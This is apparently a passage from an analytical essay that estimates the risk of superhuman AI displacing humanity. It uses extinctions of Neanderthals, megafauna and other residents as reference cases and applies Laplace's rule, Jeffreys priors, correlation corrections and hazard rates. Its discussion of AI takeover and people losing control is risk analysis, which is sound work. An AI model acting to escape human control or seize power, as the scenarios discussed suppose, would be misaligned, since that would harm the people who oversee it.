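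Skhul and Qafzeh show how easily a group's abilities can be judged by whether it survived. Villa and Roebroeks quote a suggestion that the people there "lacked the behavioral capacities" that later let Homo sapiens compete with Neanderthals. That may be true, but the main reason to believe it is that they disappeared. If they had stayed, archaeologists would probably now cite their burials and ornaments as the reason for their success.

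A similar bias affects how researchers judge the residents. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes a double standard, criticised by several specialists, of presuming until proven otherwise that Homo sapiens were capable and Neanderthals were not.

A species can also replace another without being more intelligent. In Vaesen's simulations, published as *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Neanderthals could die out on their own, so their disappearance doesn't prove that *Homo sapiens* outwitted them. Villa and Roebroeks give an example from within our own species. Farmers from the Near East spread into Europe about 7,500 years ago and largely replaced the hunter-gatherers, whose maternal lineages now make up about 16% of those in Central Europe. Nobody thinks the farmers had better brains, but their way of life could feed more people.

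Judging intelligence by evidence other than which species survived avoids circular reasoning. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than Homo sapiens, and the two species' tools and habits from the same period look about equally advanced. Neither comparison supports calling Homo sapiens a clearly more intelligent newcomer, so the Neanderthal case doesn't count, and large animals make up most of the remaining cases.

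The class could also include newcomers with any advantage, such as greater numbers. That might suit AI, since software is easy to copy. But the wider class would have to include every newcomer that was numerous yet did little harm, and nobody has compiled that list. Failed arrivals are also easy to miss, because a small group that dies out in a few generations leaves few bones.

### Whether clever newcomers usually do harm

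People were plainly cleverer than large animals such as ground sloths. But people are only one clever species, and Carlsmith makes this point with the example of chimpanzees and mice. Chimpanzees have lived alongside much less intelligent animals for millions of years, and as far as anyone knows they have never wiped one out.

Chimpanzees can severely reduce a local prey population. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by almost 90% between 1975 and 2007. Jeremiah Lwanga and colleagues concluded in 2011 that chimpanzee hunting was the main cause. The monkeys survive elsewhere in the park, so this is not an extinction.

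Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that superior intelligence doesn't usually decide extinctions. They know of no species other than humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one, and say less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Their example is the rapid spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species.

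The plants show that a species doesn't need intelligence to cause extinctions. That doesn't undermine the argument about AI, which depends on the claim that a large advantage in intelligence makes extinctions likely.

The lack of non-human examples is a better objection. A published reply to the essay accepts that intelligence rarely decides which species survive, and explains that most clever animals are only somewhat cleverer than their neighbours, so strength, speed or poison can matter more. On this account, people are so far ahead that other species' advantages can't make up for the gap. This is plausible, but it means that harm begins above some threshold, and only one species is known to have crossed it.

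Richards and colleagues also say that one species drives another extinct in three ways: by competing for resources, by overhunting, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI does none of these at present, because it can't hunt, people control its effect on the climate, and it still depends on people for power and chips. They think full automation of those supplies is distant and would give people many chances to intervene. One reply is that governments have economic and military reasons to give AI more control of infrastructure, so people may not use those chances.

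Freitas-Groff treats disease, predation and overharvesting as examples of one process, in which a species expands into an ecosystem and uses it without regard for the other species there. That seems the better description, since habitat loss now threatens more species than hunting does.

### Whether culture explains human power

If people became powerful through culture, comparing brains may pick out the wrong newcomers. The first Homo sapiens could presumably have learned physics if someone had been there to teach them. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the traits that matter most are people's abilities to learn language, learn readily from each other, and cooperate closely within their groups. These traits made science and steadily improving technology possible. He calls both "zero-to-one" differences, meaning steps from having none of something to having some, which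 can happen only once.

The encounters at Skhul and Qafzeh fit this account quite well. People with brains much like ours lived in the region for tens of thousands of years and then disappeared. The Homo sapiens who replaced the Neanderthals came in a later expansion, perhaps with better tools and larger groups. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument, that human dominance may come from storing and sharing information rather than from individual ability.

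On Vinding's view, chimpanzees were the wrong kind of newcomer, so their harmlessness is weak evidence. But AI wouldn't repeat the human step either, because people already have language and science. He also notes that chimpanzees understand almost nothing of human politics, whereas people can use physics, economics and game theory to reason about minds far more capable than their own. He concludes that the chimpanzee analogy makes a sudden takeover by one AI system look more likely than it is, though he doesn't think this justifies complacency.

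The British colonization of Tasmania is a reason to doubt that newcomers need a zero-to-one advantage, meaning an ability the existing population lacks entirely, to displace it. The settlers who arrived in 1803 and the Aboriginal people already living there all had language and technology passed down over generations. The settlers' advantages were differences of degree, with guns, ships and far greater numbers behind them. Within a few decades, violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal population, whose descendants live there today.

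Vinding's chess example also works against his argument. He uses it to argue that the range of human ability is wide and that the room above it may be small. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, peaked at 2882. Estimates put the best possible machine at about 3600. The gap between Carlsen and that machine, about 700 points, is much smaller than the gap between a beginner and Carlsen. But by Vinding's own figure, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time, so a resident species in that position would lose almost every contest.

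The culture argument is also weaker for AI than for any animal. Unlike animals, language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they start with much of what human culture took millennia to accumulate.

### Dividing by the number of clever species

Freitas-Groff quantifies the lack of harm by other clever species, citing Carlsmith's example of mice. He uses four groups of newcomers: humans, great apes, primates and invasive mammals. His calculation for great apes has three steps.

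1. Take the share of species that died out after humans arrived, such as 50% of megafauna species.
2. Count the species that are intelligent in a comparable sense. There are eight living great ape species, including humans.
3. Assume that the other seven caused no extinctions, and average over all eight: (50% + 7 × 0%)/8 = 6.25%.

Dividing 50% by all 450 or so primate species instead gives 0.11%. For genera, he divides by the four genera of great apes or the 72 genera of primates.

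| Human-caused loss | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.076% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years, divided by species | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |
| The same projection, divided by genera | 15.9% | 3.99% | 0.22% |

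The highest figure is about 1,900 times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from the choice of divisor, which can be arbitrary. The bottom two rows, for example, start from the same projection, but counting genera instead of species doubles the great ape figure and makes the primate figure about six times as large.

He chose great apes and primates because they have large frontal lobes, often use tools and intuitively resemble humans. He also thought there were roughly as many of them as there are animals whose brains are at least as large for their body size as a gorilla's or a whale's. Some primates fall well below that level, but he expected clever animals outside the group, such as marine mammals, to make up for them.

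He left out extinct species so that short-lived ones wouldn't affect the average. This excludes the closest relatives of Homo sapiens, which were probably cleverer than any living ape except us. Adding the seventeen or so extinct species of *Homo* to the eight living great apes, and assuming the added species caused no extinctions, would lower the megafauna figure from 6.25% to 2%.

The list includes invasive mammals such as rats and cats because they bring abilities that the local animals have never faced, not because they are exceptionally intelligent. Using a 2004 study of island birds by Tim Blackburn and colleagues, Freitas-Groff estimates that each predatory mammal introduced raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. The estimate is zero for each plant-eating mammal and 0.31% for invasive mammals in general.

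These figures are per newcomer, and islands often receive several. If ten predators arrived and each added an independent 0.58% risk, a bird species would face about a 5.7% chance of extinction. The figure for plant-eaters is zero, although a goat is as new to an island as a cat is. The difference is what they eat, so the risk depends on what a newcomer wants as well as what it can do.

### What the average leaves out

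The division has a justification, because Homo sapiens stands out largely for having caused so many extinctions, and counting Homo sapiens alone means choosing the newcomer by the outcome. Adding the other apes corrects for that. It would also be the right correction if the dangerous trait turned up at random among clever species.

But the average describes an arbitrary clever species, and superhuman AI is by definition more capable than people. Gorillas and lemurs are poor evidence of what it would do. If harm begins only above some threshold of ability, adding enough species below it can make the average as small as we like, but provides no evidence about a newcomer above it.

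Most of the zeros may not be proper trials either. Freitas-Groff says that the evolution of a new species very rarely drives others extinct. Neighbours have time to adapt to a species that evolves gradually among them, as African animals probably did to hominins. Homo sapiens in Australia and cats on islands arrived suddenly, and sudden arrivals have a much worse record. Tim Doherty and colleagues found in 2016 that 30 species of invasive predators had contributed to the extinction of 142 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. People had carried the predators there, so these aren't purely animal cases, but they show that a newcomer can be deadly without being clever. AI is arriving within a human lifetime, which is more like a sudden arrival than gradual evolution.

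Dividing by eight gives the same answer as assuming a one-in-eight chance that AI will affect people as Homo sapiens affected megafauna, and otherwise no chance that it wipes them out. Dividing by 450 amounts to being 99.8% sure that superhuman AI will be as harmless as a typical primate. Few people would accept that if asked directly, and many who think the risk from AI is low would reject it too. Someone who gave AI an even chance of resembling Homo sapiens in the ways that made our species dangerous would get 25%, four times the great ape figure.

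## Estimating a probability from a handful of cases

Statisticians combine a small count, such as three losses among three extinct human species, with an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. This assumption has a large effect on the answer when there are three cases, but almost none when there are three hundred.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published his rule in the 1770s, a decade after the same mathematics appeared in an essay by Thomas Bayes. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* proves the rule with Bayes's example of a billiard table, using only counting.

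1. Roll a ball along the table and leave it where it stops. It's equally likely to stop anywhere. This ball is the marker.
2. Roll more balls in the same way. A ball that stops to the left of the marker stands for a lost species, and one that stops to the right stands for a survivor. If the marker is near the right-hand end, most later balls will stop to its left, so its position represents the true rate of loss, which we can't observe.
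3. Suppose three balls all stop on the left. With the marker, there are now four balls on the table, and they leave five places for the next one, which are the two ends and the three gaps between balls.
4. The next ball is equally likely to land in any of the five places, because it rolls just as the others did. Four of them are to the left of the marker, so the chance of another loss is 4/5, or 80%.

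After n trials with s losses, there are n + 1 balls on the table, including the marker. The next ball can land in any of n + 2 places among them, and s + 1 of those are to the left of the marker, so the estimated probability of a loss is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The assumption that the marker could stop anywhere with equal probability is a **uniform prior**. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and a uniform prior means treating every rate of loss from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Three losses in a row would happen 73% of the time if the true rate were 90%, 12.5% of the time if it were 50%, and less than 1% of the time if it were 20%. Averaging all possible rates, each weighted by the probability of three losses at that rate, also gives 80%.

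Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% when there are no cases, because it starts from what Sevilla and Erdil (2022) call one virtual success and one virtual failure (*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*).

### The Jeffreys estimate and the raw frequency

A uniform prior depends on the scale used. If every probability is equally likely, some values of the odds are more likely than others, and it's hard to say whether a uniform prior on probability or on odds better represents ignorance. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives the same answer on either scale. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, with about 41% of the weight on rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% under the uniform prior.

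The Jeffreys estimate adds half a loss and half a survival to the observed counts, so s losses in n trials give an estimated probability of loss of (s + 0.5)/(n + 1). For three losses in three trials, that is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on statistical methods, warns that the uniform prior may pull estimates from small, lopsided samples too far towards 50%. The Jeffreys prior may also be more realistic for newcomer species, since most seem to wipe out almost nothing, while Homo sapiens wiped out a great deal. But choosing it for that reason relies on a judgment about newcomers, and a prior is supposed to be chosen before considering the evidence.

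Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys estimate and the raw frequency, s/n, are all cases of a formula that the English logician W. E. Johnson worked out in the 1920s, according to *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of the subject. With two possible outcomes, the formula is (s + k)/(n + 2k), where k is 1 for Laplace's rule, one half for the Jeffreys estimate and 0 for the raw frequency. Johnson's argument doesn't determine k.

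### The same tallies under each estimate

The table applies the three estimates to the tallies of extinct humans and to two more tallies that add the seven living great ape species. The last column gives the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, assuming a uniform prior.

| Tally | Laplace | Jeffreys | Raw frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3: all three extinct humans count as lost | 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 40–99% |
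| 2 of 2: *Homo floresiensis* left out | 75% | 83% | 100% | 29–99% |
| 1 of 3: absorption doesn't count as loss | 40% | 37.5% | 33% | 7–81% |
| 1 of 18: all known species of *Homo* | 10% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 1–26% |
| 3 of 10: three extinct humans and seven living great apes | 33% | 32% | 30% | 11–61% |
| 10 of 10: the same species, with loss of control counted | 92% | 95% | 100% | 72% to nearly 100% |

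The choice of method matters most when every trial ended the same way. For 2 of 2, the raw frequency is 25 percentage points above Laplace's rule, while for 3 of 10 it is only about 3 points below. The strictest count of extinct humans has no losses in two cases, which gives 25% by Laplace's rule, 17% by the Jeffreys estimate and zero by raw frequency. The choice of tally matters more than the choice of method, since Laplace's rule gives from 10% to 92% depending on the tally.

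The intervals are wide. For 3 of 3, the probability that the true rate is below some value f is f⁴. The interval starts at 40% because 0.4⁴ is about 2.5%. The interval describes the underlying rate, while the 80% is the average of all possible rates, weighted by how probable each one is. Anyone who has to give a single probability for the next trial should still say 80%, but should expect to revise it a lot after a few more cases.

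*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the standard textbook interval behaves erratically, and recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. For 3 cases out of 3, the Jeffreys interval runs from about 46% to nearly 100%, so the choice of prior moves the lower end by only 6 points.

Another check needs no prior. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff asks how high the true rate could be before a clean record would have only a 1% chance of occurring. For extinct humans, we can ask how low the rate could be before an unbroken record of losses would be equally unlikely. A true rate of 22% would produce three losses in three trials about 1% of the time, so the 3 of 3 tally is strong evidence against a rate much below a fifth. For 2 of 2, the equivalent rate is only 10%. Both figures assume that the trials are independent.

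### Why the trials aren't independent

Laplace's rule assumes that the marker stays in one place and that every ball rolls separately. For species, this means that every resident faced the same chance of loss, and that apart from this chance, nothing linked one resident's fate to another's. There are several reasons to doubt both:

- Homo sapiens was the newcomer in every trial. If our species was unusually destructive, all the residents suffered from it together.
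- Most of the encounters happened in the past 50,000 years, so many residents experienced the same swings in climate. A cold spell that weakened the Neanderthals may have weakened the Denisovans too.
- Related animals share traits. Neanderthals and Denisovans were close relatives, and all great apes breed slowly.

Vets have the same problem when they study farm animals. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that two cows from one farm are usually more alike than two cows picked from the whole country. We therefore learn less about the national herd from 50 cows on one farm than from 50 on separate farms.

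The estimate also depends on how we divide the evidence into trials. In an example from Sevilla and Erdil, two seismologists have seen no earthquakes in ten years and want the chance of another ten quiet years. The one who treats the decade as a single trial gets 2/3, while the one who treats each year as a trial gets 11/21, or 52%. They fix this with a continuous-time version of Laplace's rule, but encounters between species raise the same difficulty. The Denisovans who met Homo sapiens belonged to at least two long-separated populations. Counting them as two trials, with no new evidence, turns 3 of 3 into 4 of 4 and raises Laplace's estimate from 80% to 83%.

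### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure the overlap between related trials with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. The **effective sample size** is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the related ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from working out how much the average of n trials varies by chance. Each trial contributes its own variation, and each pair of correlated trials adds shared variation. Every trial belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the total variation is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent trials. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent trials whose average would vary as much by chance.

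Ten trials with a correlation of r = 0.5 give as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent trials. Adding more species barely helps, because the effective number of trials can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. With the same correlation, all 292 megafauna species are equivalent to just under 2 independent trials.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that treat whole groups of patients, gives the example of r = 0.01. This correlation makes almost no difference in a group of 10 people, but in a group of 1,000 it makes the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) 3.3 times as large. By the formula, those 1,000 people provide about as much information as 91 independent people.

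We can roughly apply this to the tallies by shrinking the losses and the trials by the same factor before using Laplace's rule. With r = 0.5, the 10 of 10 tally becomes 1.8 of 1.8, and its estimate falls from 92% to 74%. The 3 of 10 tally becomes 0.55 of 1.8, and its estimate rises from 33% to 40%. Both estimates move towards 50% because the evidence is weaker. The megafauna estimate falls only from 52% to 51%, but its 95% interval widens from 46–57% to about 10–90%.

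Nobody has measured r for encounters between species, and 0.5 is only an illustration. We can get a less arbitrary figure by assuming that newcomers vary from harmless to always lethal, with every degree of lethality equally likely. Two residents that face the same newcomer would then both die out one time in three, compared with one time in four if their fates were unconnected, which gives a correlation of 1/3. At that correlation, ten residents provide as much information as 2.5 independent trials, and no number of residents provides more than 3 independent trials would.

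### One newcomer, one trial

On the most pessimistic view, the evidence contains a single trial, because every case involves the same newcomer, Homo sapiens. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one. Similarly, if the fate of each resident species depended only on what kind of newcomer Homo sapiens was, the 292 megafauna species would be 292 measurements of the same thing.

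Laplace's rule then gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, and the Jeffreys estimate gives 75%. Under Laplace's uniform prior, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 16% to 99%, which rules out very little.

Counting Homo sapiens as one complete loss also exaggerates the damage. About half of the megafauna species died out, but seven other great ape species are still alive. If we score Homo sapiens as half a loss, Laplace's rule gives 1.5/3, or 50%, the same estimate it gives with no data.

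Whether the 292 cases count as many trials or only one depends on the question. Someone who flips a bent coin 292 times and gets 151 heads learns a lot about that coin but little about how another coin from the same bag will land. Similarly, the animal record is good evidence of what Homo sapiens does to large animals, but AI is like another coin from the bag. A person who expects AI to treat people much as people treated large animals can use all 292 cases, while someone who thinks AI could be any kind of newcomer has little more than one.

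The largest animals died out far more often than the smallest. This pattern helps us judge which resident species are vulnerable, but not how dangerous the next newcomer will be.

### The count of newcomers

Freitas-Groff lists past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so the raw frequency is zero. He uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives an estimate of 1/(2 + 2n) after n inventions and no extinctions. One of his estimates of the probability of extinction within 50 years is 5%, which corresponds to nine kinds of threatening invention.

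Freitas-Groff expects this 5% to be too high because the calculation ignores everything else we know, including that people have already existed for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating such figures as an upper bound.

For species, he uses plain division, which gave 6.25% for the average great ape. The sample is smaller than the number of extinct megafauna suggests, because his divisor counts newcomers. There are only eight, and one of them caused mass extinctions. From these counts, Laplace's rule gives 20%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 48%. The Jeffreys estimate is 17%, and the raw frequency is 12.5%.

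The 20% is the chance that the next clever newcomer causes mass extinctions, but a resident species might survive them. Multiplying by the 50% of megafauna species that died out gives a 10% chance that a resident species dies out, compared with his 6.25%. If the newcomers are the 450 or so living primates, the same two steps give about 0.2%, about twice his 0.11%. Laplace's rule roughly doubles the estimate whenever there is one event in many trials, because it adds one imaginary event to the one real event.

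He presumably used different methods because plain division would have given inventions a risk of zero, while for species it gave a believable number. But one harmful newcomer in eight is nearly as little evidence as no extinctions in nine, so the species estimate should get the same correction. The correction matters less than whether the other seven apes belong in the count at all.

### Estimating groups together

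Extinct humans, great apes and megafauna are different kinds of resident, and there are two obvious ways to handle them. Pooling them gives 154 losses in 302 trials, or 51%, but that figure mostly reflects the megafauna, and the three extinct humans hardly affect it. Estimating each group separately gives raw frequencies of 100% for extinct humans, 0% for great apes and 52% for megafauna, but the first rests on three cases.

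**Partial pooling** lets each group have its own rate but assumes that the rates are related, so the estimate for a small group also draws on data from the others. A simple version gives each group k imaginary trials at m, the average rate of all the groups. A group with s losses in n trials then gets the estimate (s + km)/(n + k).

The average of the three groups' frequencies is about 50%. The table shows what happens as the number of imaginary trials rises.

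| Group | Raw frequency | 2 imaginary trials | 10 imaginary trials | 50 imaginary trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct humans (3 of 3) | 100% | 80% | 62% | 53% |
| Living great apes (0 of 7) | 0% | 11% | 29% | 44% |
| Megafauna (151 of 292) | 52% | 52% | 52% | 51% |

With an average of 50% and two imaginary trials, the method is the same as Laplace's rule. As the number of imaginary trials rises, the estimates for small groups move towards the average, while the estimate for megafauna barely changes.

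The number of imaginary trials to add should depend on how much the groups' rates differ, with more added when the rates are similar and fewer when they differ widely. These groups' rates differ about as widely as they could, which is a reason to pool only a little. But three groups are too few to estimate the right number well, so a full analysis would also need a prior on that number.

Partial pooling can also estimate the probability for a group with no cases yet, such as people facing AI. The estimate is the average of the known groups, here about 50%, but its uncertainty range is nearly as wide as the differences between them. All three groups also faced the same newcomer, Homo sapiens, so pooling them still gives evidence about only one newcomer.

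### Objections to the rule

Critics have attacked Laplace's rule for two centuries, most often by ridiculing his own example. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated from past sunrises alone that the odds of the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one. Zabell shows that the ridicule was mostly unfair, because Laplace immediately added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise.

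In the case of the sun, extra knowledge raises the probability that it will rise tomorrow. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in Britain, called the rule's results "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. With AI, other knowledge could raise or lower the probability, because people design the systems but the systems may surpass every species in the record.

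A deeper objection is to Laplace's uniform prior, which assumes that if you know nothing about an event, every rate is equally likely, so the event has a 50% chance. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should therefore give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half. George Boole and others showed that the principle also contradicts itself, because the probability it gives depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

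The species tally has this problem. With two outcomes, loss and survival, three losses in three trials give an 80% chance of another loss. If we split loss into extinction and absorption, we can count the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis* as extinct and the Denisovans as absorbed. The version of the rule for several outcomes adds one imaginary case to each, so extinction gets (2 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 50%, and absorption gets 33%. The total chance of loss is then 83%. Before any evidence, the split raises the chance of loss from 50% to 67%.

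Others object that a species' history isn't like drawing balls from an urn. In the 1920s and 1930s, Johnson and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti replaced the urn with a condition called **exchangeability**. You regard trials as exchangeable if you would give the same probability to a set of results in any order. If you think the Neanderthals' fate is better evidence about our own prospects than a ground sloth's, you don't regard the two as exchangeable, and adding them up as equal trials would be a mistake. De Finetti also showed that people who start with different priors will come to agree as exchangeable cases accumulate, but three cases are far too few for that.

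### Haldane's alternative

Laplace's rule also works poorly for laws that hold without exception. After seven great ape species that haven't died out, it gives an 89% chance that the next one won't either, but only a 50% chance that the next eight will all survive. The chance that every species in an endless series will survive is zero, however long the record of survival. This is because the uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, which gives a rate of exactly 0% or exactly 100% zero probability.

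In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a way round this, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, revived after nearly a century of neglect. He gave a 50% prior probability to a universal law and spread the rest evenly over all the other rates. For extinct humans, the law would be that residents always disappear after meeting Homo sapiens. The calculation for 3 of 3 has three steps:

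1. The law predicted all three losses with certainty, and the alternative predicted them with a probability of only 1/4, so the probability of the law rises from 50% to 80%.
2. If the law is true, the next resident is certain to be lost. If it's false, Laplace's rule still applies and gives 80%.
3. The chance of another loss is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%.

The general formula is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2). The result depends on the 50% initially assigned to the law. Assigning it only 10% lowers the result from 96% to 86%. Wagenmakers and colleagues also discuss splitting the 50% between "always" and "never", which gives 93%.

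Haldane's rule fits the species record poorly because we already know that the law that all residents die out is false. Most of Africa's large animals survived Homo sapiens, including gorillas. The law could hold only for a narrower class, such as other human species, and people chose that class knowing that none of its members had survived. A law that all residents lose control is more plausible, and 10 of 10 gives over 99%, but a definition of loss that nearly every large animal meets would produce that result almost automatically.

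### When the rule is defensible

Sevilla and Erdil say that the rule performs worst when there is little evidence and good reason to think an event is rare, because the imaginary event then largely determines the answer. An easy check is to see what the rule gives with no data, which here is a 50% chance that a new arrival wipes out a resident. Someone who finds that absurd already knows something about new arrivals and should put that knowledge into the prior.

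Leaving out the case that prompted the question also helps. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, thought a first observation shows only that an event is possible, and that counting should start with the second. Sevilla and Erdil similarly drop the first event when a record is defined to start with it. Neanderthals are on every list largely because their disappearance made people think of the comparison. Leaving them out changes the count from 3 of 3 to 2 of 2 and lowers Laplace's estimate from 80% to 75%.

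The rule is most defensible when there are few cases, someone has defined a trial and a loss before looking at the results, and there's no strong reason to treat one case differently from another. The 2 of 2 tally comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions if the question is whether a third human species would have disappeared after meeting Homo sapiens. For the question about AI, the 1 of 8 count is better in one respect, because each trial is a different newcomer. But seven of the eight are apes less capable than people, so AI that surpasses people would not be typical of that list.

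*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past cases can't give a reliable estimate of AI risk because AI, unlike car accidents, has no proper reference class. That is a strong reason to keep a figure like 80% or 20% out of a law or a budget, but a weaker reason to ignore the record of other species altogether. Anyone who ignores it still has to start from some probability, and will usually choose one without saying where it came from.

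## Turning a rate per encounter into a risk per decade or century

After three losses in three encounters, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next resident will disappear too, but it doesn't give a timeframe. Neanderthals and Homo sapiens shared Europe for thousands of years, while forecasts about AI usually end within a lifetime. Carlsmith and Freitas-Groff both chose 2070. Converting the 80% into a risk by a particular date requires assuming how the danger is spread over time and how much faster an encounter with AI would run.

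The start date matters too, because AI isn't comparable to the arriving Homo sapiens until it surpasses people. If that happened in 2051, a forecast for 2076 would cover only the first 25 years of the encounter. Here, "fifty-year risk" means the risk in the first fifty years after AI surpasses people.

### Hazard rates

A **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest assumption is that the rate stays constant, as it does for radioactive atoms, which are no more likely to decay in their thousandth year than in their first. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718.

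Suppose an encounter lasts 5,000 years, near the top of Higham's range for Europe, and the resident species has an 80% chance of disappearing by the end.

1. The chance of surviving all 5,000 years is 20%, so e^(−5,000h) = 0.2.
2. Taking logarithms gives h = 1.609/5,000, or about 0.032% per year.
3. The chance of disappearing within a century is then 1 − e^(−0.032), or 3.2%. For fifty years it is 1.6%, and for ten years 0.3%.

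An 80% chance of extinction over 5,000 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 3.2% per century. Dividing 80% by fifty centuries gives 1.6%, which is too low because each century's risk applies only to a species that has survived until then. At a constant 1.6% per century, a species would have only a 55% chance of disappearing within 5,000 years.

The risk per century depends on the length of the encounter as well as its outcome. If the same 80% loss takes 40,000 years, roughly the period in which most of the megafauna disappeared, the risk is 0.4% per century. If it takes 1,400 years, the low end of Djakovic's estimate for France and northern Spain, the risk is about 11% per century, or 5.6% in fifty years.

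The shorter, regional figure seems to fit AI better, because Homo sapiens spent much of the longer periods moving into new territory, while software can reach most of the world within days.

### If the danger comes early or late

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant hazard because it fits the fossil record of many groups of species well. But that record averages over many species and millions of years, so it's weak evidence about the course of a single encounter.

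Suppose instead that the hazard starts high and falls, so that the total hazard grows with the square root of time. The resident still has an 80% chance of disappearing within 5,000 years, but the risk in the first fifty years is 15%, compared with 1.6% under a constant hazard. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, the risk in the first fifty years is only 0.016%. All three assumptions fit a record that shows only the final outcome, but their fifty-year risks differ by a factor of more than 900.

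Both patterns have occurred. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians died within a few decades of the British settlers' arrival. African apes lived alongside Homo sapiens for about 300,000 years and became endangered only recently.

Mammals as a whole look more like the apes. The loss of 4.5% of mammal species over 129,000 years is roughly 0.004% per century. The Red List projection of 15.9% for the next century is more than 4,000 times as high. Extinctions missing from the fossil record and future conservation are unlikely to close that gap. The hazard seems to depend much more on what the newcomer can do than on how long it has been around.

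AI's abilities are growing quickly, which suggests a rising hazard. But the hazard could instead fall over time. If people either learn to control superhuman AI in its first years or lose the chance for good, nearly all the danger comes at the start. Someone who believes this shouldn't spread the 80% over time, because the whole risk per encounter belongs to the first decade or so. Freitas-Groff makes the same point about other threats to humanity. The more front-loaded the risk from AI seems, the more sense it makes to use the risk per event rather than per year.

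### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Laplace's rule can also give a risk over time directly, with each year or century as a trial, but the answer depends on which unit we pick. Suppose a resident has survived its first hundred years alongside a newcomer. The rule gives a 33% chance that the resident disappears in the next century if we count each century as a trial, and a 50% chance if we count each year as one.

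Sevilla and Erdil's two seismologists saw the same ten years without an earthquake, but one put the chance of another quiet decade at 67% and the other at 52%. Sevilla and Erdil explain that the two had started from different priors without noticing. Before looking at any data, the one who counted decades gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. The one who counted years gave the first quiet year 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, which multiply to only 1/11 for the whole decade. In general, splitting the ten years into N trials gives a probability of (N + 1)/(2N + 1) for another quiet decade, which approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

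Their correction treats time as continuous and assumes that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate. It uses a prior proportional to 1 divided by the rate, the only prior that doesn't depend on whether we measure time in days or centuries. With this prior, after S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

With no events so far, that formula gives a 100% chance that none will ever happen, which is absurd. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual event:

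(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

For the earthquakes this is (1 + 10/10)^(−1), or 1/2, however we divide the decade. The formula also gives the chance that S + 1 points placed at random on a line T + t years long all land in the first T years.

Three extinct human species with 5,000 years of exposure each give 15,000 species-years, though only the Neanderthals' share comes from well-dated sites. The chance of no extinction in fifty years is then (1 + 50/15,000)^(−4), or 98.7%, so the risk is about 1.3%. This is close to the 1.6% from the constant hazard because both calculations use the same three losses and the same 5,000 years.

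### Whether the rule fits extinctions

A species dies out only once, so its extinction rate can't be estimated from repeated events, as a region's earthquake rate can. Adding up species-years makes an estimate possible, but only if every species faced the same constant rate. That is a strong assumption when one of them was a metre-tall human on a small island and another ranged across Europe and Asia.

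The estimate also depends on how the observation period is chosen. When a period is defined to start with an event, Sevilla and Erdil leave that event out of the count. Here, each human species' period is defined to end with an extinction. Leaving out one extinction for the same reason changes the exponent from −4 to −3 and lowers the fifty-year risk from 1.3% to 1.0%.

Leaving out the survivors makes a much bigger difference. The seven other living great ape species have also lived alongside Homo sapiens, and those years count as exposure without an extinction. Crediting each with 50,000 years, which is cautious for the African species, brings the total to 365,000 species-years and lowers the fifty-year risk to about 0.05%, some 24 times lower. But nearly all of those years came before guns, mines and plantations, so the lower risk mainly reflects how apes fared beside Stone Age people.

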